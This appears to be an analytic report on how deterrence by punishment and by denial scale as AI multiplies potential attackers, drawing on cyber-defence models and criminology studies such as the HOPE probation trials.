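Baliga and colleagues prove that better attribution can weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. One of its two warning signals appears only after Saudi attacks, so that signal makes Iran certain that Saudi Arabia is responsible. The other makes it 76% sure that Israel is responsible, which is just enough for it to retaliate. The threat of retaliation makes Israel forgo one in five opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia one in two.

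Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi. The signal that used to prove Saudi guilt no longer does, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia then starts to attack at every opportunity, which lowers Iran's confidence that Israel is guilty after the other signal to about 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

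In another example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States sometimes sees suspicious activity from North Korean servers even when there has been no attack. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When they find it, they can retaliate with certainty. But suspicious activity without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm, so they retaliate less in those cases. With the paper's numbers, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third.

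Both results depend on the attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. Baliga and colleagues also identify four improvements that always help, or at least never hurt:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender can always tell who made the newly detected ones;
- detecting more attacks of every kind, without making it harder to tell who was responsible;
- reducing false alarms;
- failing to notice an attack instead of noticing it and suspecting the wrong attacker.

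The last of these is surprising, but it happens because detecting an attack that the defender would not punish anyway only makes her evidence about other attackers less clear. This gives a state that faces many unknown hackers a reason not to buy systems that report many more break-ins without helping to identify who made them.

Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does better if she can commit to a policy in advance, but that policy shouldn't always be to retaliate more. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, she may do best to promise less retaliation. She should also increase the threat most against the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive, since there is little use in threatening a group that would attack regardless. Trager and Zagorcheva instead propose concentrating on the most dangerous group, a strategy that relies on groups competing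 to be less violent.

### What would raise the capacity

AI could help investigators search records, compare malicious programs and link attacks to one another. Robert Kadlec's plan against biological attacks relies partly on such gains. But a plan does not show how many more attackers the state will punish, and analyzing evidence is only part of the work of punishing them.

Suppose a case takes 60 days of analysis and 40 days of interviews, negotiations with foreign police and court hearings. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the case takes 46 days, and the same staff can handle just over twice as many cases. In the baseline example, this raises the tipping point from 50 attacks a year to about 109. Even instant analysis would raise it only to 125. If the same technology enables five times as many people to attack, the state is worse off than before.

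The gain is even smaller if many of the hackers are abroad and other countries won't arrest them. A government that identifies 100 hackers a year but can get only five of them arrested has a capacity of about five, and identifying another 100 would hardly change that. Pressure on countries that shelter hackers might then raise capacity more than any software. The government can also impose lesser penalties from a distance, by freezing the hackers' money or publishing their names so that they cannot safely travel. These penalties require less cooperation from other countries but deter less.

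AI should help investigators most against people who attack repeatedly. A single break-in may leave too little evidence to identify anyone, but 30 break-ins by the same person give investigators 30 chances to find a mistake, provided they can tell the cases are connected.

Another approach is to make punishment so easy that capacity hardly matters. A city could use cameras to fine all 1,000 of Kleiman's illegal parkers every day, because each car has a number plate. Computer intruders have no equivalent identifier, but a government could create one by making everyone prove their identity before they use certain tools or services. It could then trace ordinary users as well, which is what Buterin fears.

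### What data would settle the matter

The argument that punishment fails against large numbers of attackers rests on two claims that researchers could test separately. One is that the chance of punishment falls as cases pile up. To test this, police forces could record the share of cases they solve before and after a sudden rise in attacks, such as one that follows the release of a new hacking tool. Comparing busy forces with quiet ones would be less reliable, because governments tend to hire more police where there is more crime.

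A police force could test the other claim, that some attacks are untraceable whatever the effort, by assigning extra investigators to randomly chosen cases and seeing whether it solves more of them. If it does, money can raise K. If it doesn't, the evidence is missing and more staff will not help. Kleiman and Kilmer's theory can be tested by seeing whether attacks stay rare after a temporary increase in enforcement ends. If attacks return at once, the population probably does not have two stable states, or the increase was too small to move it from one to the other.

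All of these tests need a reliable count of attacks, but many victims never report being attacked. If half the attacks go unreported, the true chance of punishment is half the figure that the police calculate. The tests would also need to count attackers. A hundred break-ins by two people look the same in most crime figures as a hundred break-ins by a hundred people, but the state could end the two-person series with two arrests.

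## How the cost of denial grows with the number of attackers

Denial seems to scale better than punishment with the number of attackers, because a shared defence works against all of them at once. But defenders have to pay for some defences again with every attack, and people who can attack at almost no cost have reason to keep trying even if they nearly always fail.

### What the defender pays for

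Some defences cost the same however many attackers and targets there are. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, gives the example of Windows Update, which sends Microsoft's repairs to its users' computers. Other defences cost more with each target. A company that wants a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into its network, has to buy its own, and Healey puts the world market for these tests at about $1.1 billion. Some defences also cost more with each attack, because they use up something each time, such as an interceptor missile or an analyst's time to check a suspicious login.

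The table applies these costs to the 10,000 clinics of the earlier example. All the prices are invented.

| Defence | Price | Cost with 1,000 attempts a year | Cost with 1 million attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: one repair to software that every clinic uses | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| For each target: protecting each clinic's computers | 100 per clinic | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| For each attack: an analyst checks the attempt | 5 per attempt | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

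Checking each attempt is by far the cheapest defence when attempts are rare, but at a million attempts it costs a hundred times as much as the shared repair. Healey criticises most security work for still protecting one organisation at a time. He argues that to overcome the attackers' advantage, "each dollar must defeat hundreds or thousands or millions" of theirs.

Enough attackers can overwhelm a defence that uses limited resources on each attack, just as they can overwhelm the police. Suppose the clinics' analysts can check 500 attempts a year, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time if an analyst checks it and 3% of the time if nobody does. With 500 attempts, the success rate is 1%. With 1,000, the analysts check only half, the average success rate is 2%, and the baseline attacker breaks even. Above 1,000 attempts a year, attacking is profitable, so this kind of denial also has a tipping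 point.

The number of interceptors a defender needs can grow faster than the number of incoming missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a standard model in which a ship's crew fires the same number of interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor works 70% of the time and the crew fires two at each of ten missiles, 0.9 missiles get through on average. Against 100 missiles, firing two at each would let nine through on average. To keep the average below one, the crew needs four interceptors per missile, or 400 instead of 20, which is twenty times as many interceptors for ten times as many missiles.

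### A threshold that numbers do not move

Without punishment, an attack is not worthwhile when the chance of success, p, is below c/B, the cost of trying divided by the benefit of success. For the baseline attacker this threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. It is the same for ten such attackers or ten million, because one person's failure does not make another's success more likely. A shared defence that lowers p below the threshold therefore deters all of them.

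The threshold does fall with the cost of trying. If AI cuts that cost from 20 to 1, the threshold for p falls from 2% to 0.1%. Suppose each 100,000 the defender spends on a shared defence halves p. Lowering p from 3% to 2% then costs about 58,000, and lowering it from 3% to 0.1% costs about 491,000. The defender has to spend more than eight times as much, even though the number of attackers has not changed.

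In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Herley considers the extreme case in which attacks cost nothing and only a perfect defence deters. He thinks costs are higher than that, arguing that otherwise criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic.

In Herley's account, much of the cost comes after the break-in. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. Thieves can steal millions of passwords but cannot recruit enough mules to use them all, and Herley reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

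Ransomware has since made this easier. Healey says that cryptocurrency transformed criminals' ability to collect money on a large scale, and quotes an estimate that some common criminal businesses cost nearly $3,800 a month to run and could bring in up to $1 million. If the payoff is $1 million, a month's work is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 0.4%. Because $1 million is a maximum, the true threshold is probably higher, but the estimate suggests that 2% may be generous to the defender.

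AI will not necessarily cut all of an attacker's costs. Suppose the baseline attacker spends 12 of its 20 units on technical work and 8 on arranging payment and staying hidden. If AI makes the technical work free, the threshold falls only to 0.8%. Measures against money mules or launderers maintain the part of c that AI does not reduce.

Some of the technical work is a fixed cost, which an attacker pays once and spreads over many attempts. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that the large initial cost of developing an attack makes attackers delay using new flaws, and support this with data from two million attack signatures. If a tool costs 10,000 to write and works for 1,000 attempts, it adds 10 to the cost of each. If defenders repair the flaw after 250 attempts, it adds 40 to each. Assuming the attacker's other costs are 10 per attempt,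 the repair raises c from 20 to 50 and the threshold from 2% to 5%, so the attacker gives up even though p is still 3%.

That advantage disappears if AI writes the tool for 500. Even with a repair after 250 attempts, the tool adds only 2 to the cost of each attempt, and the threshold is 1.2%. Quick repairs discourage attackers most when the tools they break are hard to replace.

### Attackers who try anyway

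Undeterrable attackers ignore the threshold, so the risk from them still grows with their number. If A of them each make one independent attempt with success probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^A. With 50 such attackers and a 2% success rate, the chance is 64%, even if the defence is good enough to deter everyone else.

The formula requires the attempts to be independent, and many today are not. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that the copies of a computer worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because each copy tries the same thing. If all 50 attackers used the same downloaded program against one clinic, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 2%, not 64%. Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worries that AI will let each attempt be different.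 AI would then make the same number of attackers more dangerous, even if none of them became more skilful.

To keep the risk at 64% with 500 undeterrable attackers, the defender has to cut p to about 0.2%, and with 5,000 to about 0.02%. The cost depends on how p responds to spending. If every 100,000 spent halves p, as above, each tenfold increase in attackers adds about 330,000, so the cost grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of attackers. If instead each halving of p requires doubling total spending, perhaps because the remaining flaws are rarer and harder to find, the cost grows in proportion to the number of attackers. A defender who spent 500,000 to reach 2% would then need a total of 5 million to reach 0.2% and 50 million to reach 0.02%.

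Lohn's formulas suggest that the defence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attackers. He considers an attacker who must get past every one of a target's layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and systems that flag unusual behaviour. If each layer fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, ten layers keep the chance of a breach by any of five attackers at 0.1%. By the same formula, 27 layers would do the same against five million attackers, so a millionfold increase in attackers requires fewer than three times as many layers.

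He gets a similar result for defences that only slow an intruder down until somebody notices. If getting past each layer takes as long, on average, as detecting the intruder, keeping the risk at 0.1% takes 21 layers against a million attacks and 35 against a trillion. Speed matters much more than the number of attacks. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, the defence needs 42 layers instead of 21.

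The benefit of adding layers depends on the layers failing independently. If one attacker in 1,000 can get round all of them, for instance by stealing an administrator's password, extra layers cannot bring p below 0.1%, and 1,000 undeterrable attackers have a 63% chance of at least one success. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for monitoring. A fifth monitor that reads the same activity log as the other four adds almost nothing, because an intruder who forges the log evades all five.

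Attackers can also learn. In another of Lohn's models, a defence that an attacker has broken once stays broken for him, but each attempt risks discovery. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of discovery at each attempt, 100,000 separate attackers together have a less than 5% chance of even one breach. Doubling the number of defences reduces that chance to about one in 50 million. Lohn does not include the further benefit to the defender that a repair prompted by one intruder may also stop others.

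The model counts defences but not the work of responding to intruders. Lohn assumes that after each discovery the defender repairs whatever the intruder broke, for example by resetting passwords or changing permissions. If 100,000 discoveries each take 20 units of work, the total is 2 million units, and it grows in proportion to the number of attackers unless software does the work. He also assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves because defenders might be listening. Attackers who pooled what they learned would need far fewer attempts each.

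### Weakest links and average targets

Denial may also get more expensive as the number of targets grows. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own land. The whole island is only as safe as the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. If 10,000 clinics shared a patient database that an intruder could reach through any of them, and each clinic had an independent 99.99% chance of keeping intruders out, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did.

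Most internet users neglect basic precautions and come to no harm in a given year, even though computer security experts have often said that a defender must close every gap while an attacker needs to find only one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, attributes this to the attacker's need to make a profit on average. Someone who attacks a million people at once therefore faces the total of all their efforts, rather than only the weakest person's. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth.

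If 300 of the 10,000 clinics have an open flaw and attackers cannot tell which, an attack on a random clinic succeeds 3% of the time. Repairing 100 of the 300 lowers the success rate to 2%, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The other 200 still have the flaw, but nobody attacks them either. On this view, a defender does not need to repair every weak target, because protecting some also protects the rest.

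Whether denial works depends on how hard it is to find the weak targets. In Herley's analysis, if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker must succeed one time in 20 to make money, he needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the targets worth attacking as among the others. That is a very demanding requirement. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have cancer as among women who do not, even after decades of work on mammography.

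Giving each victim individual attention also takes a lot of effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who works this way has to ignore nearly everyone else.

AI may weaken both protections, because it could make searching and individual attention very cheap. In the earlier example, 200 clinics have an open flaw. If software can test any clinic for the flaw at a cost of 1, an attacker needs about 50 tests to find an open clinic, then pays 20 to attack it and collects 1,000, for a profit of 930. To deter him, the defender has to repair clinics until only ten are open, when the search alone would cost 1,000. Cheap search lets attackers find the weak targets, so the defender has to protect almost every target.

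Herley also argues that two billion internet users cannot each face a determined attacker, because there are too few attackers. Even two million would be outnumbered a thousand to one. This was a good argument when every attacker was a person, but if each of two million people could run a thousand capable AI agents, there would be one agent for every user. The attackers would still have to earn more from the agents than they cost to run.

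Shared defences avoid the problem of the unprotected clinic because they reach all users together, but they also give attackers a more valuable target. In SolarWinds, one of Healey's examples, a single intrusion into a software company reached 18,000 organisations, and the intruders actively entered about 110 of them. Nagaraj and Lee work out when such a target becomes the better choice for attackers. Suppose robbing one clinic brings in 1,000, while breaking into the clinics' common software supplier brings in 100 from each clinic but costs 49,000 more. The supplier is the better target once it has more than 500 clinics as customers.

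In the attacker's formula, each new customer raises B for an attack on the supplier, which lowers the threshold c/B. A supplier that wants to deter attackers therefore has to keep strengthening its protection as it grows, though this is still far less work than protecting each customer separately.

### When both sides spend more

Attackers and defenders may get better tools at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when both increase their efforts equally, this favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

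In one model of software flaws, attackers and defenders search the same program, and an attacker can use any flaw he finds that the defender has not found. Each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort. Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, on average one of the attacker's ten is also among the defender's, so the attacker has nine he can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 on average. Beyond that point, the number of flaws both sides have found grows faster than the number the attacker has found, so he has fewer he can use. If each finds 90, he has nine, and if each finds all 100, he has none.

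Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point must stop attacks there. With enough spending, the defender must be able to protect every point fully. With less spending, gaps must remain that the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. A wall along a border meets all four conditions. Missile defence probably does not, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky around a ship. More missiles on both sides would therefore favour the attacker at every level of spending.

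They leave attacks with pathogens, phishing and various forms of terrorism for later research. The pattern is therefore a reason for optimism about software, not about defence in general. It also depends on nobody adding new flaws during the search. Companies release new code all the time, so the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender at every stage because the attacker would have fewer flaws that only he knows about.

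The threshold c/B determines how many flaws the defender has to find to deter attackers. Suppose each attempt lets an attacker find one of the 100 flaws at random, so that p is the share the defender has missed. When an attempt costs 20, attackers are indifferent with two flaws left, so the defender deters them by finding 99. When an attempt costs 1, even one remaining flaw gives a 1% chance of success, ten times the threshold, so the defender has to find all 100. Equal improvements on both sides eventually favour defence in this model, but when attempts cost this little, defence deters nobody until it is complete.

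### Blocking attacks and discouraging them

When a defence lowers p, some attacks that would have succeeded fail, and some people decide not to attack. Nagaraj and Lee put both effects into one equation. They work at the Federal Reserve, but they write in a personal capacity and describe the paper as preliminary. They study AI agents that can take financial actions, and they consider a defence that removes a dangerous ability in advance, for instance by placing a hard limit on the trades an agent can make.

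In their model, an attacker chooses how much effort to exert, and harm is proportional to his effort times the share of the dangerous ability that remains. The burden of each added unit of effort rises steadily, so he exerts effort in proportion to the prize, which is itself proportional to the remaining share. If the defender removes half the ability, the attacker halves his effort, and the expected harm falls to a quarter. For any small further cut, blocking and discouragement contribute equally to the reduction in harm.

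The equality follows from how Nagaraj and Lee describe the cost of effort, not from measurement, and they say that their parameters are illustrative. The proportions differ in this report's own example. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1,000 from a success, and their costs of trying are spread evenly between 10 and 30. At a success rate of 3%, they all attack and 30 succeed. At 2.5%, everyone whose cost is above 25 gives up, which leaves 750 attackers and about 19 successes. Blocking alone would have reduced successes from 30 to 25. The further drop to about 19 happens because 250 people stop trying.

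Discouragement therefore accounts for more than half of the benefit here, but it would contribute nothing if all 1,000 attackers were undeterrable. It would also contribute nothing if every attempt cost 1, because a 2.5% success rate would still be far above the threshold. Researchers can measure the effect of discouragement by comparing the fall in attempts with the fall in the success rate after a defence improves, if they can count failed attempts.

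### How denial strengthens punishment

Reducing the gain from attacking also reduces the risk of punishment needed to deter. Cutting p from 3% to 2.5% halves the baseline attacker's gain from 10 to 5, so a punishment of 50 deters him at a 10% risk instead of 20%. For a state that can punish ten attackers a year, the tipping point doubles from 50 attacks a year to 100, with no increase in its capacity to punish.

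The effect gets stronger as the success rate nears the threshold. At a success rate of 2.1%, the tipping point is 500 attacks a year, and at 2% there is no tipping point, because attacks are unprofitable even without punishment. If every 100,000 of spending halves the success rate, cutting it from 3% to 2.5% costs about 26,000, slightly more than the cost of one prosecution in the clinic example. Doubling the number of punishments would cost 200,000 a year if attackers kept testing the threat.

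Denial does less to strengthen punishment when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs the attacker 1, the same cut in the success rate, from 3% to 2.5%, lowers the attacker's expected gain only from 29 to 24 and raises the tipping point only from about 17 attacks a year to about 21. To double the tipping point, the defender must cut the success rate to 1.55%, which costs about 95,000.

Better defences can also produce evidence. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, stronger defences force an intruder to make more attempts, and each attempt may expose him. This helps police who lack clues, but not those who already have more good cases than they can pursue.

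### Both methods at different scales

The table compares denial and punishment used separately. It assumes that 1% of the people able to attack cannot be deterred and each make one attempt a year, that the others are like the baseline attacker, and that the success rate is 3% before the defender improves anything. In a "wave", everyone able to attack does so. The punishments listed are the minimums needed, and the success rate has to be slightly below the figure given.

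| People able to attack | Cost of trying | Punishments a year to prevent a wave | Punishments a year to end a wave | Success rate that deters without punishment | Chance that an undeterrable attacker succeeds, relying on punishment | Chance that an undeterrable attacker succeeds, relying on denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | under 1 | 20 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | under 1 | 58 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |
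| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 200 | 2% | 26% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 580 | 0.1% | 26% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 78% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 29 | 2,900 | 0.1% | 78% | 5% |

Increasing the number of potential attackers from 100 to 5,000 multiplies the punishments needed by 50 but doesn't change how low the defender must keep their success rate to deter them. A lower cost of trying affects denial more than punishment. When that cost falls from 20 to 1, the state needs about three times as many punishments, but the defender must reduce the success rate to a twentieth of what was enough before.

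The risk in the last column is lower where attempts cost less only because the defender has had to build a much stronger defence to deter anyone, and that defence also stops most of the undeterrable attackers. If attempts cost 1 and the defender reduces their success rate only to 2%, nobody is deterred, all 5,000 people attack, and about 100 succeed.

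## Whether the risk of punishment restrains large numbers of people

The attacker's formula treats a 10% higher chance of punishment and a 10% heavier punishment as equally discouraging. But research on ordinary crime, the best-measured case of many offenders whom nobody knows in advance, finds that offenders respond more to the chance of arrest than to the length of the sentence. The American criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, thinks that arrest itself produces most of the deterrent effect, partly because an arrested person can lose his job and his family's respect whatever the court decides. The economists Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the overall evidence for deterrence mixed, but they find far less evidence that crime responds to the severity of punishment than that it responds to police.

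### What longer sentences add

These effects are hard to measure because crime also influences punishment. A city with a lot of crime may hire more police, so a simple comparison can make police look ineffective. Prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders off the streets, which is not deterrence. Nagin therefore sets aside most of the older studies of imprisonment and relies on five that he finds convincing.

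Three of the five studies found no deterrent effect. Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, exposed people with earlier felony convictions to much longer federal sentences for gun crimes. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond with cities where gun homicide had followed a similar trend, and adults with juveniles inside Richmond, and saw no apparent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending in Florida at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts. The fall was very small and could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

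Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's law under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had an arrest rate about 20% lower than people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. However, the prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have. In a randomised trial, David Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. The courts had these people's names and could jail anyone who didn't pay, so the threat was close to certain.

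Nagin infers that the first short period of punishment deters people and that further years add little. This fits the impatient attacker described earlier, who treats 20 years in prison as if they were about five.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of punishment does restrain people. When Italy released prisoners early, anyone who reoffended faced the rest of his old sentence as well as the new one. Researchers found 7.4% fewer convictions for each 10% added to the remaining sentence. A reviewer for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving doubts that fear of punishment explains this result. Prisoners with less time left had also spent longer in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to offend.

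Goncalves and Mello (2022), in *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, studied the effect of fines using nearly 1.7 million speeding tickets from Florida. Highway patrol officers there often write down a speed below the true one, which lowers the fine. Some do this much more than others, so a driver's fine depends partly on which officer stops him. A $125 increase in the fine reduced the share of drivers who committed another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points.

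The table compares these results with two figures that Hahn (2025), in *Swift and Certain Punishment*, gives in arguing for more certain punishment.

| Increase of 10% in | Estimated effect | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of police | 5–10% less crime | Hahn names no study |
| Imprisonment | 1–2% less crime | Hahn names no study, and prison also stops crime by confinement |
| Speeding fine (Florida) | 0.7% fewer drivers reoffending | Shows the effect of paying a fine, not of the threat |
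| Remaining sentence (Italy) | 7.4% fewer convictions | Time already spent in prison also differed |

Research on the death penalty settles little about whether severe punishment deters, though it would seem to be the strongest test. Tyler concludes from decades of research without evidence of deterrence that executions don't deter. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, instead cites the National Academy of Sciences, which called the research "uninformative" about whether executions raise or lower homicide rates.

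### The officer on the corner

Terror alerts let researchers measure the effect of police on crime. Washington's alert level rose from yellow to orange four times between March 2002 and July 2003, for reasons unrelated to street crime. Police presence apparently rose by half during the alerts. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found significantly less crime around the National Mall at those times.

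Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and street corners produced half of all calls to the police. They roughly doubled patrols at some of these places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13% compared with the others. Hahn's figure implies a larger drop. If every 10% more police cut crime by 5 to 10%, doubling the police would cut it by roughly 30 to 50%. The comparison is inexact because extra patrols at a few busy corners differ from a larger police force, but the gap is a reason not to apply Hahn's figure to large changes.

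Nagin distinguishes between police acting as "sentinels", who deter potential offenders by being visible where a crime might happen, and as "apprehension agents", who look for the culprit afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. He also doubts that better investigations make arrest much more likely.

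Studies of police numbers give limited evidence for deterrence by punishment because they can't separate it from deterrence by denial. A burglar who sees an officer outside a shop expects both to fail and to be arrested, so the officer lowers the chance of success (p) and raises the chance of punishment (q) at the same time. A state that faces hackers or poisoners usually has to work as an apprehension agent, catching attackers after they act, and the evidence that this deters is weaker.

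Evidence from Denmark supports the same conclusion. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud and similar crimes changed less. Computer crime is closer to fraud than to robbery because police on patrol would not see it.

Offenders' beliefs also limit the effect. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. With that threshold, the tipping point in the baseline example would fall from 50 attacks a year to 33. Tyler also describes a study in which publicity about a crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence until drivers learned that the true risk was still low, and then offending returned to its old level. Kleiman and Kilmer's simulated offenders kept obeying because they never learned that the true risk was low.

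### Testing swift and certain punishment in Hawaii

HOPE, the Hawaiian probation programme that Kleiman counted as a success, was designed to escape the tipping point. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that ordinary probation was stuck at that point, with drug tests too infrequent and sanctions too rare. Probationers who were punished usually went to prison for months, and occasionally for years.

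Hawaii's HOPE probation programme made punishment lighter and much more likely. A judge warned probationers that every violation would lead to jail. They phoned a hotline every morning and had to take a drug test before 2 p.m. if it announced their colour. Anyone who failed went before a judge, usually within 72 hours, and then to jail for a few days. Officers reported violations on a two-page form instead of writing a long report, so each punishment took little work. The programme began with 35 people in 2004 and took about four years to reach 1,500, because it could punish every violation only while most people obeyed. Judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths, and Hawken and Kleiman found that longer terms worked no better.

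The National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012) describes a trial of HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme. Researchers selected 493 people at high risk of breaking the rules and randomly assigned two-thirds of them to HOPE. After a year, those in HOPE were 55% less likely than the others to have been arrested for a new crime and 72% less likely to use drugs. By 2015, 28 states had similar programmes.

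The agency then paid for a larger randomised trial, with 1,504 people in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Larry Orr compared the two trials in a post for Straight Talk on Evidence.

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, usual probation | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, usual probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
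| Months of follow-up | 12 | 12 | 21 | 21 |

Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, concluded that HOPE was unlikely to bring better results at lower cost for most people at moderate to high risk. A separate trial in Delaware also found no benefit. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations from 18 studies and found a statistically significant but small effect on reoffending. WSIPP assessed research up to 2017 for Washington State in *"Swift, certain, and fair" supervision*. Its findings were slightly more favorable, with an estimated 60% chance that the benefits exceed the costs.

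The four counties followed the model closely, so poor execution does not explain the difference. The National Institute of Justice's *A Hopeful Approach* (2017) suggests that some of them limited prison time for people who lost probation, which made the final threat weaker than in Hawaii. Judges also had no precise guidance on when to revoke probation. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained and that other places might not match the cooperation between Hawaii's agencies.

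Orr adds that the Hawaiian result may have been partly a fluke. Later evidence from Hawaii is inconclusive. Over 76 months, people assigned to HOPE averaged 0.91 new charges and the comparison group 1.12, a much smaller gap than in the first year. But about 35% of the comparison group had moved into HOPE by then, which would shrink the gap even if the programme worked well. Given the failures elsewhere, it is more likely that Hawaii was a favourable place, or that the trial was lucky, than that the method works everywhere.

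In the larger trial, near-certain punishment did improve compliance with some probation rules. National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30% of people on HOPE missed an appointment with their probation officer, compared with 44% of the others, and that fewer failed to pay their fees and fines. HOPE made punishment nearly certain for a missed appointment or a failed drug test, but it did not make the police any better at solving burglaries. The lack of an overall advantage is therefore weak evidence against the deterrent effect of certain punishment, but stronger evidence against the idea that reliably punishing small offences also prevents serious ones.

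Campaigns against gangs and drug dealers followed a similar course. In Boston, police called gang members to meetings and promised to use every legal means against a gang if any of its members committed serious violence. Hahn credits this campaign with a 63% fall in youth homicide, and the one in High Point, Kleiman's other example, with a 57% fall in violent crime. Nagin reports that later evaluations of High Point found much smaller effects than the early ones had.

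### People who attack for a cause

According to Tyler, deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes that express anger or arise in the heat of the moment. Terrorism fits neither description well, since it is often both planned and motivated by anger. Tyler describes the research on terrorism as complex and not well developed. He concludes from it that weighing costs and benefits is not a key reason people join terrorist groups or carry out attacks, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end terrorism.

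These conclusions are weaker than they sound. Tyler's example of a cost-benefit motive is economic grievance, and a person who doesn't care about money may still care strongly about staying free until the attack. A threat can also reduce attacks without ending a campaign. The START review discussed earlier found that some groups hold back when they expect an operation to fail, which fits Tyler's summary if the groups fear failure more than prison.

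Tyler gives no separate results for arrests, the killing of leaders or harsher penalties, nor for people who attack alone. These measures could have very different effects. An arrest removes one attacker and may lead investigators to others. Killing a leader may disorganise a group, but it does not hinder a person who has no leader. A longer sentence does little to deter someone who expects to die. A general finding that deterrence does or does not work against terrorists is therefore of little use to a government choosing among these measures.

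Tyler is more definite about backlash. He cites research finding that policies which discouraged state repression and made the state more legitimate reduced terrorism, and he thinks a sense of injustice plays a large part in radicalisation. A government that overestimates the power of force may alienate a community, get less obedience than it expected and respond with still harsher measures. If a round of arrests deters 15 of 100 people who are considering an attack but angers 20 others into considering one, the number of potential attackers rises to 105.

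Harsh measures can also lower the chance of catching offenders. Tyler finds that people who regard the police as legitimate are more willing to report crimes and identify criminals. A relative or friend may be the only person who notices that someone is preparing an attack alone, and whether they call the police depends partly on how they expect officers to behave. Police can be firm without losing this help. In one study of high-crime locations, officers trained to treat people fairly both reduced crime and gained legitimacy.

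### From burglary to rare and dangerous means

The finding on severity probably also applies to people who could release pathogens or disable power grids. If a very long sentence adds little deterrence for burglars, there is no obvious reason why it would make up for a tiny chance of arrest among these people. Nagin's point about arrest may apply more strongly to some of them, since a trained biologist can lose her career and reputation as soon as she is arrested. But as the means to do such harm get cheaper, more of the people who have them will have no career to lose.

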